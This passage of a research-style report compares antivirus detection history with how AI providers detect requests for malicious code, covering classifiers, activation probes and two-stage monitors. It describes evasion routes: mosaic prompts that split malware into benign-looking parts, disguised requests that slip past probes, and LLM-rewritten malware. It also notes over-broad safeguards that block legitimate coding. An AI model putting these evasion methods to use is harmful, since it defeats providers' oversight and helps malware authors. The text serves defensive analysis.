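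Ten computers are still a small sample of harmless use, and false positive rates can vary greatly with the kind of user. *Behavioural Detection and Prevention of Malware on OS X* (2016) reports a detector for Apple computers that caught all the malware in its test, with a false positive rate from 0% to 20% depending on the type of user. Its patterns matched programs that start a Unix shell, which runs typed commands. Software developers and administrators presumably use such programs far more often than other people.

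Researchers also tried combining many weak clues instead of looking for an exact match. Canzanese (2015) used more than 55,000 malware samples and 3.5 million system-call recordings from Windows computers, and compared detectors at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Classifiers that learned how to weight each piece of evidence were more accurate than signature-based detectors. The best input was a count of three-call sequences. Call sequences alone could therefore be useful after all, if the detector considered enough of them at once.

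### Judging a download by its source

A behavioural detector on the victim's computer can't classify a program until the program starts, but a reputation-based detector can classify it earlier. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Google built into Chrome to check Windows programs as people downloaded them.

The browser first checked the download's web address against a list of known malicious ones, and its site and publisher against a list of trusted ones. These local checks settled about 70% of downloads. For the rest, the browser sent Google's server a description of the download, but not the file itself. The description included the download's web address, the IP address of the server it came from, the pages that had led to it, the file's size and hash, and any digital signature from its publisher.

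Google's server kept running counts for each of these features. If users had downloaded ten programs from one IP address and six were malicious, the count for that address was six out of ten. The server kept similar counts for websites and for blocks of neighbouring addresses, over periods from one day to about three months. A rule applied when a feature had enough downloads and a high enough share of them were malicious, and a single matching rule triggered a warning.

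To identify which earlier downloads were malicious, Google used a separate system that examined programs and ran them in virtual machines. CAMP supplemented this behavioural analysis by extending the verdict on one file to other files from the same source, including files that nobody had analysed.

No single rule was good enough. When Rajab and colleagues set the website rules strictly enough that more than 95% of flagged downloads were malicious, each rule caught less than 20% of malicious downloads. The IP address rules did slightly worse. Most detected downloads triggered only one rule, so the rules caught largely different downloads and worked much better in combination. In June 2012, CAMP caught about 70% of malicious downloads. Its false positive rate was around 1% for most of the six-month test and rose to about 2% on three occasions. Counting the downloads that the browser approved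 without asking the server, Rajab and colleagues put the effective rate at 0.6% when the server's rate was 2%.

CAMP served about 200 million users and handled eight to ten million requests a day. The researchers also gave four antivirus products about 8,400 programs that CAMP had flagged. The best product flagged 25% of them, and all four together flagged less than 40%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the products because they had no network access and so could not consult their makers' reputation data.

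### Spreading suspicion through a graph

Symantec's Polonium system judged a file by the computers it appeared on and the other files on those computers (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011). Tens of millions of customers had agreed to let Symantec collect anonymous lists of the programs on their computers. Three years of these reports covered about 48 million computers and 903 million files.

Polonium assumed that good files tend to appear on many machines and bad files on few. It also assumed that machines with a good reputation are more likely to hold good files. A careless user who has already installed several malicious programs is a likelier source of another. The calculation went as follows:

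1. Draw a graph with a point for every machine and every file, and a line from each machine to each file found on it. This graph had 37 billion lines.
2. Give every point a starting score. Files that experts had labelled good started with a 99% probability of being good, and files labelled bad with 1%. The score of an unlabelled file depended on how many machines had it, and the score of a machine on a secret formula about how people used it.
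3. Update each file's score using the scores of all the machines that hold it.
4. Put the new file scores into the formula for machine reputation, so that a machine with many suspicious files loses standing.
5. Repeat from step 3 until recall stops improving at a false positive rate of 1%.

Each line between a file and a machine had little effect on the odds that the file was good. A file on a good machine had a probability of 0.501 of being good, against 0.499 on a bad one. Even a machine that was certainly good therefore multiplied those odds by only 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004. A thousand such machines would multiply the odds by about 55, but three would hardly change them.

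An earlier version of the algorithm passed file scores directly back along the same lines to the machines. The machines' scores then changed too much, which distorted the file scores. Chau and colleagues suspected that a machine's general record was a more reliable guide than the files on it, so step 4 uses the reputation formula.

Polonium's developers held back a tenth of the labelled files for testing. For files present on at least four machines, recall was 84.9% after one round of the algorithm and 87.1% after seven, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate check on files customers were then encountering, Symantec's experts found that Polonium raised the recall of the company's existing methods by ten percentage points. That may be the more useful figure, since Symantec meant Polonium to work alongside other methods.

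### New files have no reputation

For files on only two or three machines, Polonium's recall was 48%, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. About 850 million of the 903 million files, or 94%, each appeared on only one machine, and the published tests did not cover them. Chau and colleagues proposed labelling a file "unknown" until about five machines had reported it. Under that rule, a thousand password stealers that each reached one victim would all remain "unknown".

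New machines have the same problem, because they have sent few reports to judge them by. Chau and colleagues suggested using a rough estimate for both files and machines until the next full calculation.

*Guilt by Association* (2014) described a later system that instead linked files that often appeared together on the same machines and passed labels along those links. It labelled 79% of malicious files and 99% of harmless ones more than a week before the best existing techniques did. However, the system still could not link a file to others until customers had encountered it.

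CAMP treated the lack of a reputation as a warning sign. Chrome told users that a file was "not commonly downloaded" if Google had never analysed it, no trusted publisher had signed it, and neither the file nor its website was popular, but users could still keep it. Rajab and colleagues followed the websites behind such files for ten days in November 2012. By the next day, 74% of the sites no longer appeared in users' requests, probably because their operators kept moving to avoid blocklists. Google's analysis system later cleared 8% of the sites, but when the researchers examined the most popular of those by hand, almost all were hosting dangerous programs.

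In the Norton data, by contrast, nearly all one-off files were harmless, but many of them were created on the user's own computer rather than downloaded. CAMP also checked the publisher and the website before classifying a file as unknown, so a new program from an established company could pass.

Using publishers' reputations also helped with software updates. An update has a new hash and no history, but if a trusted publisher has signed it, it can be judged by that publisher's record. Google added a publisher or website to the trusted list only after at least 90 days without any sign of malice, and it kept checking their files afterwards. Software from an honest programmer with no signature and few users still triggered the warning.

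### A campaign that kept changing its files

In February 2012, CAMP detected a campaign that spread fake antivirus software. The programs on each website changed about every ten minutes, and half of the websites were active for less than seven minutes. Over about two weeks, Rajab and colleagues counted more than 13,000 website names and 41,000 different program files. They submitted one of the files to a service that runs about 40 antivirus engines, and only one engine recognised it.

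The analysed samples nevertheless all behaved the same way, making the computer unusable and offering to repair it for a registration fee. The operators used only five IP addresses for the whole campaign. Chrome was warning users about the files even before Google had obtained a sample, because the files had no reputation.

Rajab and colleagues suspected that the operators kept using the same IP addresses because few widely used blocklists included them. If so, the addresses were a good clue mainly because defenders had made little use of them. The operators had more reason to keep the programs' behaviour the same, since they got people to pay by disabling their computers.

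## Which lessons of antivirus history carry over to a model provider?

Antivirus companies recovered from each setback by finding something that stayed the same, such as a virus's decrypted body or the few IP addresses behind a campaign. A model's outputs have no constant body, so a provider has to find something else that stays the same.

### Four methods and their counterparts

| Antivirus method | Provider's counterpart | Where the likeness holds | Where it breaks |
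| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures | Comparing each output with known malicious outputs | Both need the same pattern to appear again | A virus copied itself, while a model writes each program afresh |
| Emulation | Reading the code, or running it in isolation, to learn what it does | Both look past the form of the code | An emulator uncovered a fixed body that a signature could match |
| Behavioural detection on the victim's computer | Analysing a sequence of requests | Both combine steps that may look harmless separately | Malware has to act on the victim's computer, but an operator can take some requests elsewhere |
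| File reputation | Account history | Neither depends on the content, and both are weak for newcomers | A file seen once never earns a reputation, while an account adds to its history with every request |

Signatures are the least useful of the four. Checking for them may still be worth the small effort for files that customers upload, because an operator who wants a model to modify existing malware has to supply the malware, and an antivirus company may already have a signature for it.

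A provider seldom needs an emulator to remove a disguise, because models usually write readable source code. An emulator also wouldn't give it a fixed body to search, because the thousand password stealers don't share one. The provider has to work out what each program does, by having a classifier read the code or by running it on an isolated computer. Running it has the old problems of time limits and programs that act only under certain conditions. It also has a new one, because a model often writes a single function that does nothing until someone adds the rest.

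A customer's sequence of requests is only loosely comparable to a program's behaviour on a computer. A password stealer has to read the stored passwords, so a monitor on the victim's machine can observe that step. An operator does not have to ask one provider for every part of the program, or ask for the parts in an order that reveals its purpose. If the operator does use only one provider, the requests may be linked much as system calls are. Kolbitsch and colleagues had to check whether one call's output became another call's input to avoid false alarms on ordinary software. A provider could similarly check whether a customer has pasted an earlier output into a later request.

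Antivirus researchers also disagreed about whether to model malicious or normal activity. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) found that the self-decrypting code attackers inject into running programs was too varied to model, and they thought modelling normal content was more promising. That approach is hard to apply to a provider's traffic as a whole, because customers ask for almost anything. It may suit a single account with settled habits, such as a company that has used the same product the same way for a year.

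Account history fits the problem of unique outputs better than file reputation does. A new file has no reputation, but a customer's history accumulates even if no two outputs are alike. However, a new account has no history, and an attacker using a stolen API key inherits its owner's good record.

### What a provider can see and do

The provider has the request, which an antivirus company never sees. Customers can lie about their purpose, but they still have to describe the program well enough for the model to write it.

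The provider also sees revisions. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking operator who used its models to develop and refine Windows malware. The operator signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement, and then abandoned it. OpenAI still connected the accounts and banned them. An antivirus company would probably have seen only the versions the operator released.

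A provider can refuse to write a program. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked direct malicious requests in all the cases the company described that October. But an operator can also make indirect requests, and OpenAI still had to ban accounts.

A model provider can also keep its detector on its own servers, whereas antivirus companies have to give theirs to customers, some of whom are criminals. On AVCheck, a website that police seized in May 2025, malware developers could test their programs against many antivirus products before releasing them. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that the tests used real antivirus tools, and TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* adds that the tests raised no alarms at the antivirus companies.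 A developer could therefore fail these tests any number of times without the companies finding out.

An operator can't take a copy of a provider's classifier and do the same. They can test it directly only by sending requests and seeing which ones succeed, and each attempt leaves a record under some account. A refusal still gives the operator some information, so the provider has an advantage only if it notices the failed attempts.

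### What the provider misses

A model provider rarely sees a program run against a victim, so it may never find out that its detector missed a password stealer. This makes the detector harder to improve, whereas Google and Symantec could learn from files that had reached their users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that AI is only one part of a larger ecosystem and that the company shares its findings to strengthen defences elsewhere.

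The provider may also see only harmless-looking parts of a malicious program. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can consist of functions that are each benign. If a user requests the functions in separate conversations, there is no reason for a filter that checks one output at a time to block any of them. The paper compares this to an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots that may not harm humans each perform an innocent step in a poisoning.

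Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompts" for requests that each ask for one part of a malicious program, which the user then assembles. They say that defending against such prompts is in most cases futile. That conclusion applies to filters that examine each output in isolation. The user also has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, so the method helps a skilled programmer more than a beginner. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the method may not always be practical and that researchers would have to assess the risk case by case.

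### Cohen's proof

Apart from these practical difficulties, there are mathematical limits on detection. The oldest concerns viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can separate every virus from every other program without error. Cohen counted a program as a virus if it infects other programs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that can examine any program and always correctly determines whether it is a virus.
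2. Someone could then write a program, P, that runs D on P itself.
3. P infects other programs if D classifies it as harmless, and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus.
4. D is therefore wrong about P whichever answer it gives, so a detector that is never wrong can't exist.

The argument has the same form as Turing's proof about the halting problem. It shows that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

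Cohen thought watching behaviour would not avoid the problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, may compile a new version of itself. By Cohen's definition that makes it a virus, although a legitimate one. A monitor would have to judge whether the compiler's input was malicious, which again means judging code by its appearance. Cohen's later journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987), describes defence against viruses as infeasible in large classes of systems.

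The proof is about a detector that handles every possible program, always finishes, and never misses a virus or flags a harmless program. If false alarms are allowed, the task can become trivial, since a detector that flags every program misses no viruses.

A provider that keeps its detector secret makes the detector's mistakes harder to find but does not eliminate them. Secrecy would stop an operator from copying the detector into P, but the theorem does not depend on anyone being able to write P. The program exists as a possible sequence of characters, and the detector would be wrong about it.

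### Harder viruses and an easier task

Cohen's program defeats one detector, but a different detector might catch it. Cohen also made the general point that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that detects it, and for any scheme, there is a virus that evades it.

Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) went further. As Spinellis summarises it, no error-free algorithm can detect certain viruses that can evolve to contain the detection program itself. This assumes that the virus can put any detection program into one of its copies, so whichever detector a company chooses, some copy contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The result holds even if the detector is allowed to confuse one virus with another, but not if it is allowed to flag harmless programs.

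In 2003, Spinellis, a computer scientist, considered an easier task that was closer to what scanners did. The scanner only has to determine whether a file is a mutated copy of a known virus. The virus has a limited length, and the type of computer it runs on is also known.

Spinellis proved that identifying a mutating virus of bounded length without error is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses an artificial virus that tests combinations of true and false values for a logic problem as it copies itself. One particular copy can appear only if some combination solves the problem. A scanner that could always quickly tell whether the virus can produce that copy could therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

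This virus is easy to detect if a few false alarms are acceptable. A scanner could flag every file with the right general form, including some that the virus could never produce, in time proportional to the file's length. Spinellis thought users would accept such a scanner because harmless programs rarely match the pattern of a known virus.

A provider should worry most about that last assumption. Harmless programs seldom looked like Spinellis's virus, but a program that exports saved passwords for its owner may look much like one that steals them.

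### Limits on filtering a model's output

Glukhov and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language models. They began with Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, if a question about what programs compute has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Enforcing a rule against writing malware requires answering such a question, so no filter can enforce the rule perfectly on all the programs a model might write.

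Glukhov and colleagues say themselves that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because it assumes unlimited memory and real models have bounded inputs and outputs. Their next result covers bounded outputs, but it needs other assumptions:

- The model can follow a user's instructions to transform its answer in any reversible way.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know whether this is so.
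- A harmful answer still counts as harmful after the transformation if the user can recover it.

Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a transformed version of a harmful one, so a filter that examines only the output must allow everything or nothing. Models made mistakes with complicated transformations in 2023, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to remove that limitation.

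A provider has an advantage over this filter because it normally has the prompt that requested the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result on outputs would not apply to a method that examined inputs and outputs together. Such a method would still face undecidability and mosaic prompts. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out methods that read a model's internal state, although they doubt that these could guarantee reliable detection.

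They conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem. Machine learning can make evasion harder, but they want providers to add access controls and user monitoring, which security practitioners have long used for problems that nobody can solve completely.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) derives a different kind of limit, on what a filter can do with a realistic amount of computation. Its results depend on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which let someone hide a message quickly but make recovering it take a set amount of work. Cryptographers have proposed several, based on problems they believe to be hard.

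In the first result, Ball and colleagues proved that, for some models, no prompt filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The proof also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter lets most of them through.

The restriction to "some models" matters. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they answer that an outside body may have to impose a filter without access to the model's internals. Such a filter should work for any model, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee. This is a fair reply for a regulator checking other companies' models, but a provider needs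 a filter only for its own models.

The second result covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues proved that for every model, there is a second model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the original model's safe ones. This result is stronger in one respect, because it applies even to filters that use more computation than the model. It also assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, such as the long-term consequences of following the model's advice.

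They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A complete password stealer in readable code is presumably much easier to judge, but a single function from one may not be.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that government auditors should have access to its internals. A provider already has that access, so it can use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state while the model runs. Their result on prompt filters assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights, so it doesn't cover such a probe. A provider can also use more computation for filtering, though this makes the service slower and more expensive.

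### What the theorems leave open

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) warns against overstating these results. They show that every detector must be wrong about some inputs, but a detector could still be right almost all the time. Antivirus companies have always had to choose between missing too many viruses and annoying customers with false alarms.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a theorem about filters for a model that could produce any finite text. If a rule about the model's outputs is undecidable, every filter misclassifies infinitely many of them, and every filter that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The error rate can still be tiny, because the model may almost never write the misclassified texts. Amer and colleagues found that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's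 average error.

They also proved that, for any fixed pattern of use, a filter can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking permitted ones as rarely as desired. Such a filter is essentially a finite list of approved texts, and it blocks everything else. The proof gives a provider little practical help, because the list would have to be impossibly long if the model seldom writes the same program twice.

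Two restrictions make perfect filtering possible in theory. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many forbidden texts, so a perfect filter exists, although no general method can construct one for every length. If each program finishes within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a tester can run it for that many steps and see whether it takes a forbidden action.

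A low average error rate can also hide a serious failure. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and half of the attackers' requests get a malicious program past the filter. In a million requests, the filter would let through 50 malicious programs, yet its error rate would be only 0.005% if it made no other mistakes. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule specify which errors are tolerable, at what rate, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary.

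Attackers also have limited resources. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find that prompt. Vassilev aims to keep testing and updating the guardrails until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have.

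Monitoring a program as it runs is theoretically easier than judging its text. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect, but says it is difficult to define malicious behaviour without also prohibiting useful behaviour. According to Amer and colleagues, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if the rule is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it in time. If the violation is handing over a forbidden text, the monitor has to judge the text, which is the original problem. A provider that gives code to a customer faces this problem. When a model's code runs on the provider's own servers, the provider could instead block harmful actions as the code runs, but only those it has managed to specify.

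Even perfect analysis of the code can't settle every case, because the same program may be harmless for one customer and malicious for another. An administrator might use a password-export program on the company's own computers, while a thief uses an identical copy on someone else's. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence about the customer.

The theorems about detecting malicious content do not limit what a provider can learn from evidence outside that content. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that had tried to develop malware, including programs for stealing login details. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups, which it could not have done by analyzing the code alone. It made the link because it had seen the account holders post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

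In 1984, Cohen had already suggested looking beyond the code. After showing that perfect detection was impossible, Cohen proposed accepting some errors and setting a threshold for reporting events that were rare in normal use. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, so Cohen wanted it to adapt in ways that were hard to work out. Cohen also suggested recording which users had affected each file, since a user whose influence turned up in many files might be spreading a virus. None of the systems Cohen examined even recorded who owned a program when somebody else ran it.

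## Can a classifier recognise malicious code it has never seen?

The impossibility theorems rule out a filter that is always right, but a provider can still use one that is usually right. Providers now rely heavily on output classifiers, which are models that score another model's output for harm, usually reading the prompt as well. The most detailed published tests of these classifiers concern chemical and biological weapons. The figures for cyber misuse are less complete, but suggest it is harder to detect.

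### Learning from examples

To build a classifier, developers train a language model on a large set of labelled texts to score harmful texts near 1 and harmless texts near 0. Unlike a signature, the classifier contains no piece of a known malicious file, and it can score any text, including one that shares no long phrase with its training examples. The provider chooses a threshold and acts on any text that scores above it.

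A language model is a good starting point for a classifier because it has already learned that differently worded texts can mean the same thing. The thousand password stealers have different variable names and loops, but each one collects saved passwords and sends them to a stranger. A classifier that has learned to recognise this combination could flag all of them. But training only rewards a classifier for separating the harmful examples it receives from the harmless ones. If most of the harmful examples happened to use the same programming library, the classifier might learn to look for the library instead of the theft.

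Varied training examples make this less likely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic produced them. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions on these subjects, with both harmless and harmful answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased the results so that the same meaning appeared in many wordings under the same label. They also added ordinary harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms.

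Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information, none of which were in the training data. Claude refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. This is good evidence that a classifier can recognise harmful text in unfamiliar wording, at least in chemistry.

### Checking the request and the answer

An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes any code. But the program's purpose may not be clear from the prompt, and a short prompt can produce a long program, so the provider also needs to check the output.

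Customers expect to see text as the model writes it, so the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built scores the answer after every token, although waiting for the complete answer would be simpler. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the full answer will be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

During training, the classifier also makes a prediction at every token of each example, and the training compares each prediction with the label of the whole text. Sharma and colleagues found that using the highest score so far as the prediction helped, because the system can't reverse its decision to stop an answer.

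A customer may already have part of a program when the system blocks the rest. That will often do little harm, since an incomplete password stealer, for example, usually won't work, but a skilled programmer might be able to finish it.

The classifiers that looked for chemical-weapons information increased refusals in Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

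A classifier that reads only the answer has trouble when the answer makes little sense without the question, which often happens with code. A customer may paste in a program and ask for a change, and the model may return only the lines that differ. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. The new classifier was harder to defeat in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to read the answers.

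### Reading the model's internal state

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model has already processed. An activation probe avoids most of this work by using numbers, called activations, that the main model has already computed. The model produces thousands of activations for each token at each of its layers. They contain information about the text so far, probably including what the requested program is supposed to do. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates harm.

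A linear probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is complicated because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two programs begin with the same 50 harmless lines, but only one program is malicious. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for those shared lines. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could score the shared lines as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token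 would not stop an answer.

The resulting probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

Probes can do much worse on texts unlike those in their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this for probes tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, but programmers often send a model large amounts of existing code along with a question.

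The simplest probe in the study averaged the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a malicious request contains 20 tokens that each score 5, and every harmless token scores −1. With 80 harmless tokens in the prompt, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request. In the study's test, this probe missed 99% of malicious requests in very long prompts.

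Kramár and colleagues fixed most of the problem by averaging scores over groups of ten neighbouring tokens and using the highest average. In the example, that average would be 5 however long the prompt was. Their selected probe missed 3% of malicious requests in long prompts. But a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to produce one high score. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, while another design, which relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens, flagged 82%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

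### Sending doubtful cases to a second stage

Probes take so little compute that a provider can run one on every exchange and save a more compute-intensive classifier for the suspicious ones. Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried it on a month of real traffic. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and flagged about five exchanges for refusal.

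The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag only leads to another check. Its misses matter more, since the second stage never sees an exchange that the first lets through. The provider therefore sets a low threshold for flagging at the first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, all of which screened for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

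| System | Computing cost, compared with the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system was also the hardest of the four to defeat in testing. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement looks much smaller against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073%. Adding the probe seems mainly to have saved money, since the two-stage system without it refused slightly less traffic. These percentages are not false positive rates, because some refused requests may have been harmful.

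Google's version uses two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as malicious if it is above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combined system could also do better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

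### Results for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse partly because it is difficult to detect. Malicious requests closely resemble security professionals' questions and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common. The table shows results for two of the probes and for two Gemini models given written instructions for spotting malicious requests.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | False alarms on harmless security questions | Malicious requests missed in short prompts | Malicious requests missed in multi-turn conversations |
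| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% |

All four detectors were much more likely to raise a false alarm about a harmless security question than about ordinary code. For the probes, this is partly because the researchers set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. A provider with other priorities could set the thresholds to catch more attacks, but it would also interrupt more programmers.

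People who try to evade such detectors sometimes succeed. Flash missed 21% of deliberately disguised requests, and the selected probe missed 42%.

The study helped Google add probes to the public versions of Gemini. But it measured only how well a detector recognises users' requests for malicious help, so it doesn't show how well one would recognise malicious code in the model's answers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a model it released in 2026, reports the recall of one monitoring system in two fields. The test cases included borderline conversations from real use, cases from the company's investigators and synthetic examples.

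| What the monitor read | Recall in biology | Recall in cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, so the monitor may catch a larger share of plainly malicious requests. The gap between biology and cybersecurity is still informative, although the two sets of cases may not have been equally hard. If "overall" means that the monitor flagged the prompt, the answer or both, then reading the prompts as well as the answers raised recall by about five points in biology but by less than one in cybersecurity. In that case, when the monitor missed a malicious cyber exchange in the answer, it usually missed it in the prompt too. The recall figures are harder to judge without a false positive rate, which the results do not include, because a monitor can always catch more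 by flagging more.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a monitor of the same design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It identifies the subject and does not try to judge harm.
2. If the subject matches, a model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules works out which kind of threat the answer contains, if any. It blocks answers that the rules class as high-risk.
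3. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also read Astra's activations. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished, and then either blocks the answer or continues it.

The pause limits how much of a malicious program a customer receives while the slower check runs. However, a request for an ordinary-looking component of such a program might not count as cybersecurity, and then the reasoning model would not examine it.

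OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own refusals, before any monitor intervenes, so they are not a classifier's recall. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

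Anthropic has also accepted more false alarms to catch more attacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block one technique for getting the model to find software flaws. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Because Anthropic trained the classifier on that specific technique, the 99% figure is little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones.

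When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false alarm may therefore leave the user with a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic still acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, says that the new model's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

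Developers can sometimes reduce such errors by describing harmless uses more precisely. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier, which had started out very broad. The company consulted experts and rewrote the constitution to set out permitted uses in detail.

### Malware rewritten by language models

Researchers have also tested detectors on known malware that a language model has rewritten. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used an open-weight model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware samples. More than 72% of the variants had lower detection rates than the original samples. Some detectors may still catch these variants, and rewriting can break a program. The researchers checked whether variants of four samples still worked, and at least 66% of the harder-to-detect ones did.

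The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes similar experiments with older models. In one, researchers used GPT-3.5 to make 400 variants of four types of malware and tested 160 of them against six antivirus products. In another, which used GPT-3, detection rates varied widely and some variants escaped most antivirus engines. Hortea and colleagues, by contrast, found that one static signature matched every variant in their study. The drop in accuracy evidently depends on the malware, the model and the features the detector examines.

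These results don't transfer directly to a provider's classifier, which can also read the conversation. When a customer asks a hosted model to rewrite malware, the original is normally in the prompt, so the classifier can score both versions and the instruction itself. A rewrite may therefore be easier for a provider to detect than for an antivirus company.

When a program is written from scratch, the provider has no original to examine. OpenAI's 79.8% recall on answers is the most relevant of these figures to that case, but it covers many kinds of cyber misuse and does not separate familiar programs from new ones. A more direct test would exclude whole families of malware from a classifier's training data, then measure its recall on new programs that do the same jobs.

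### The dual-use objection

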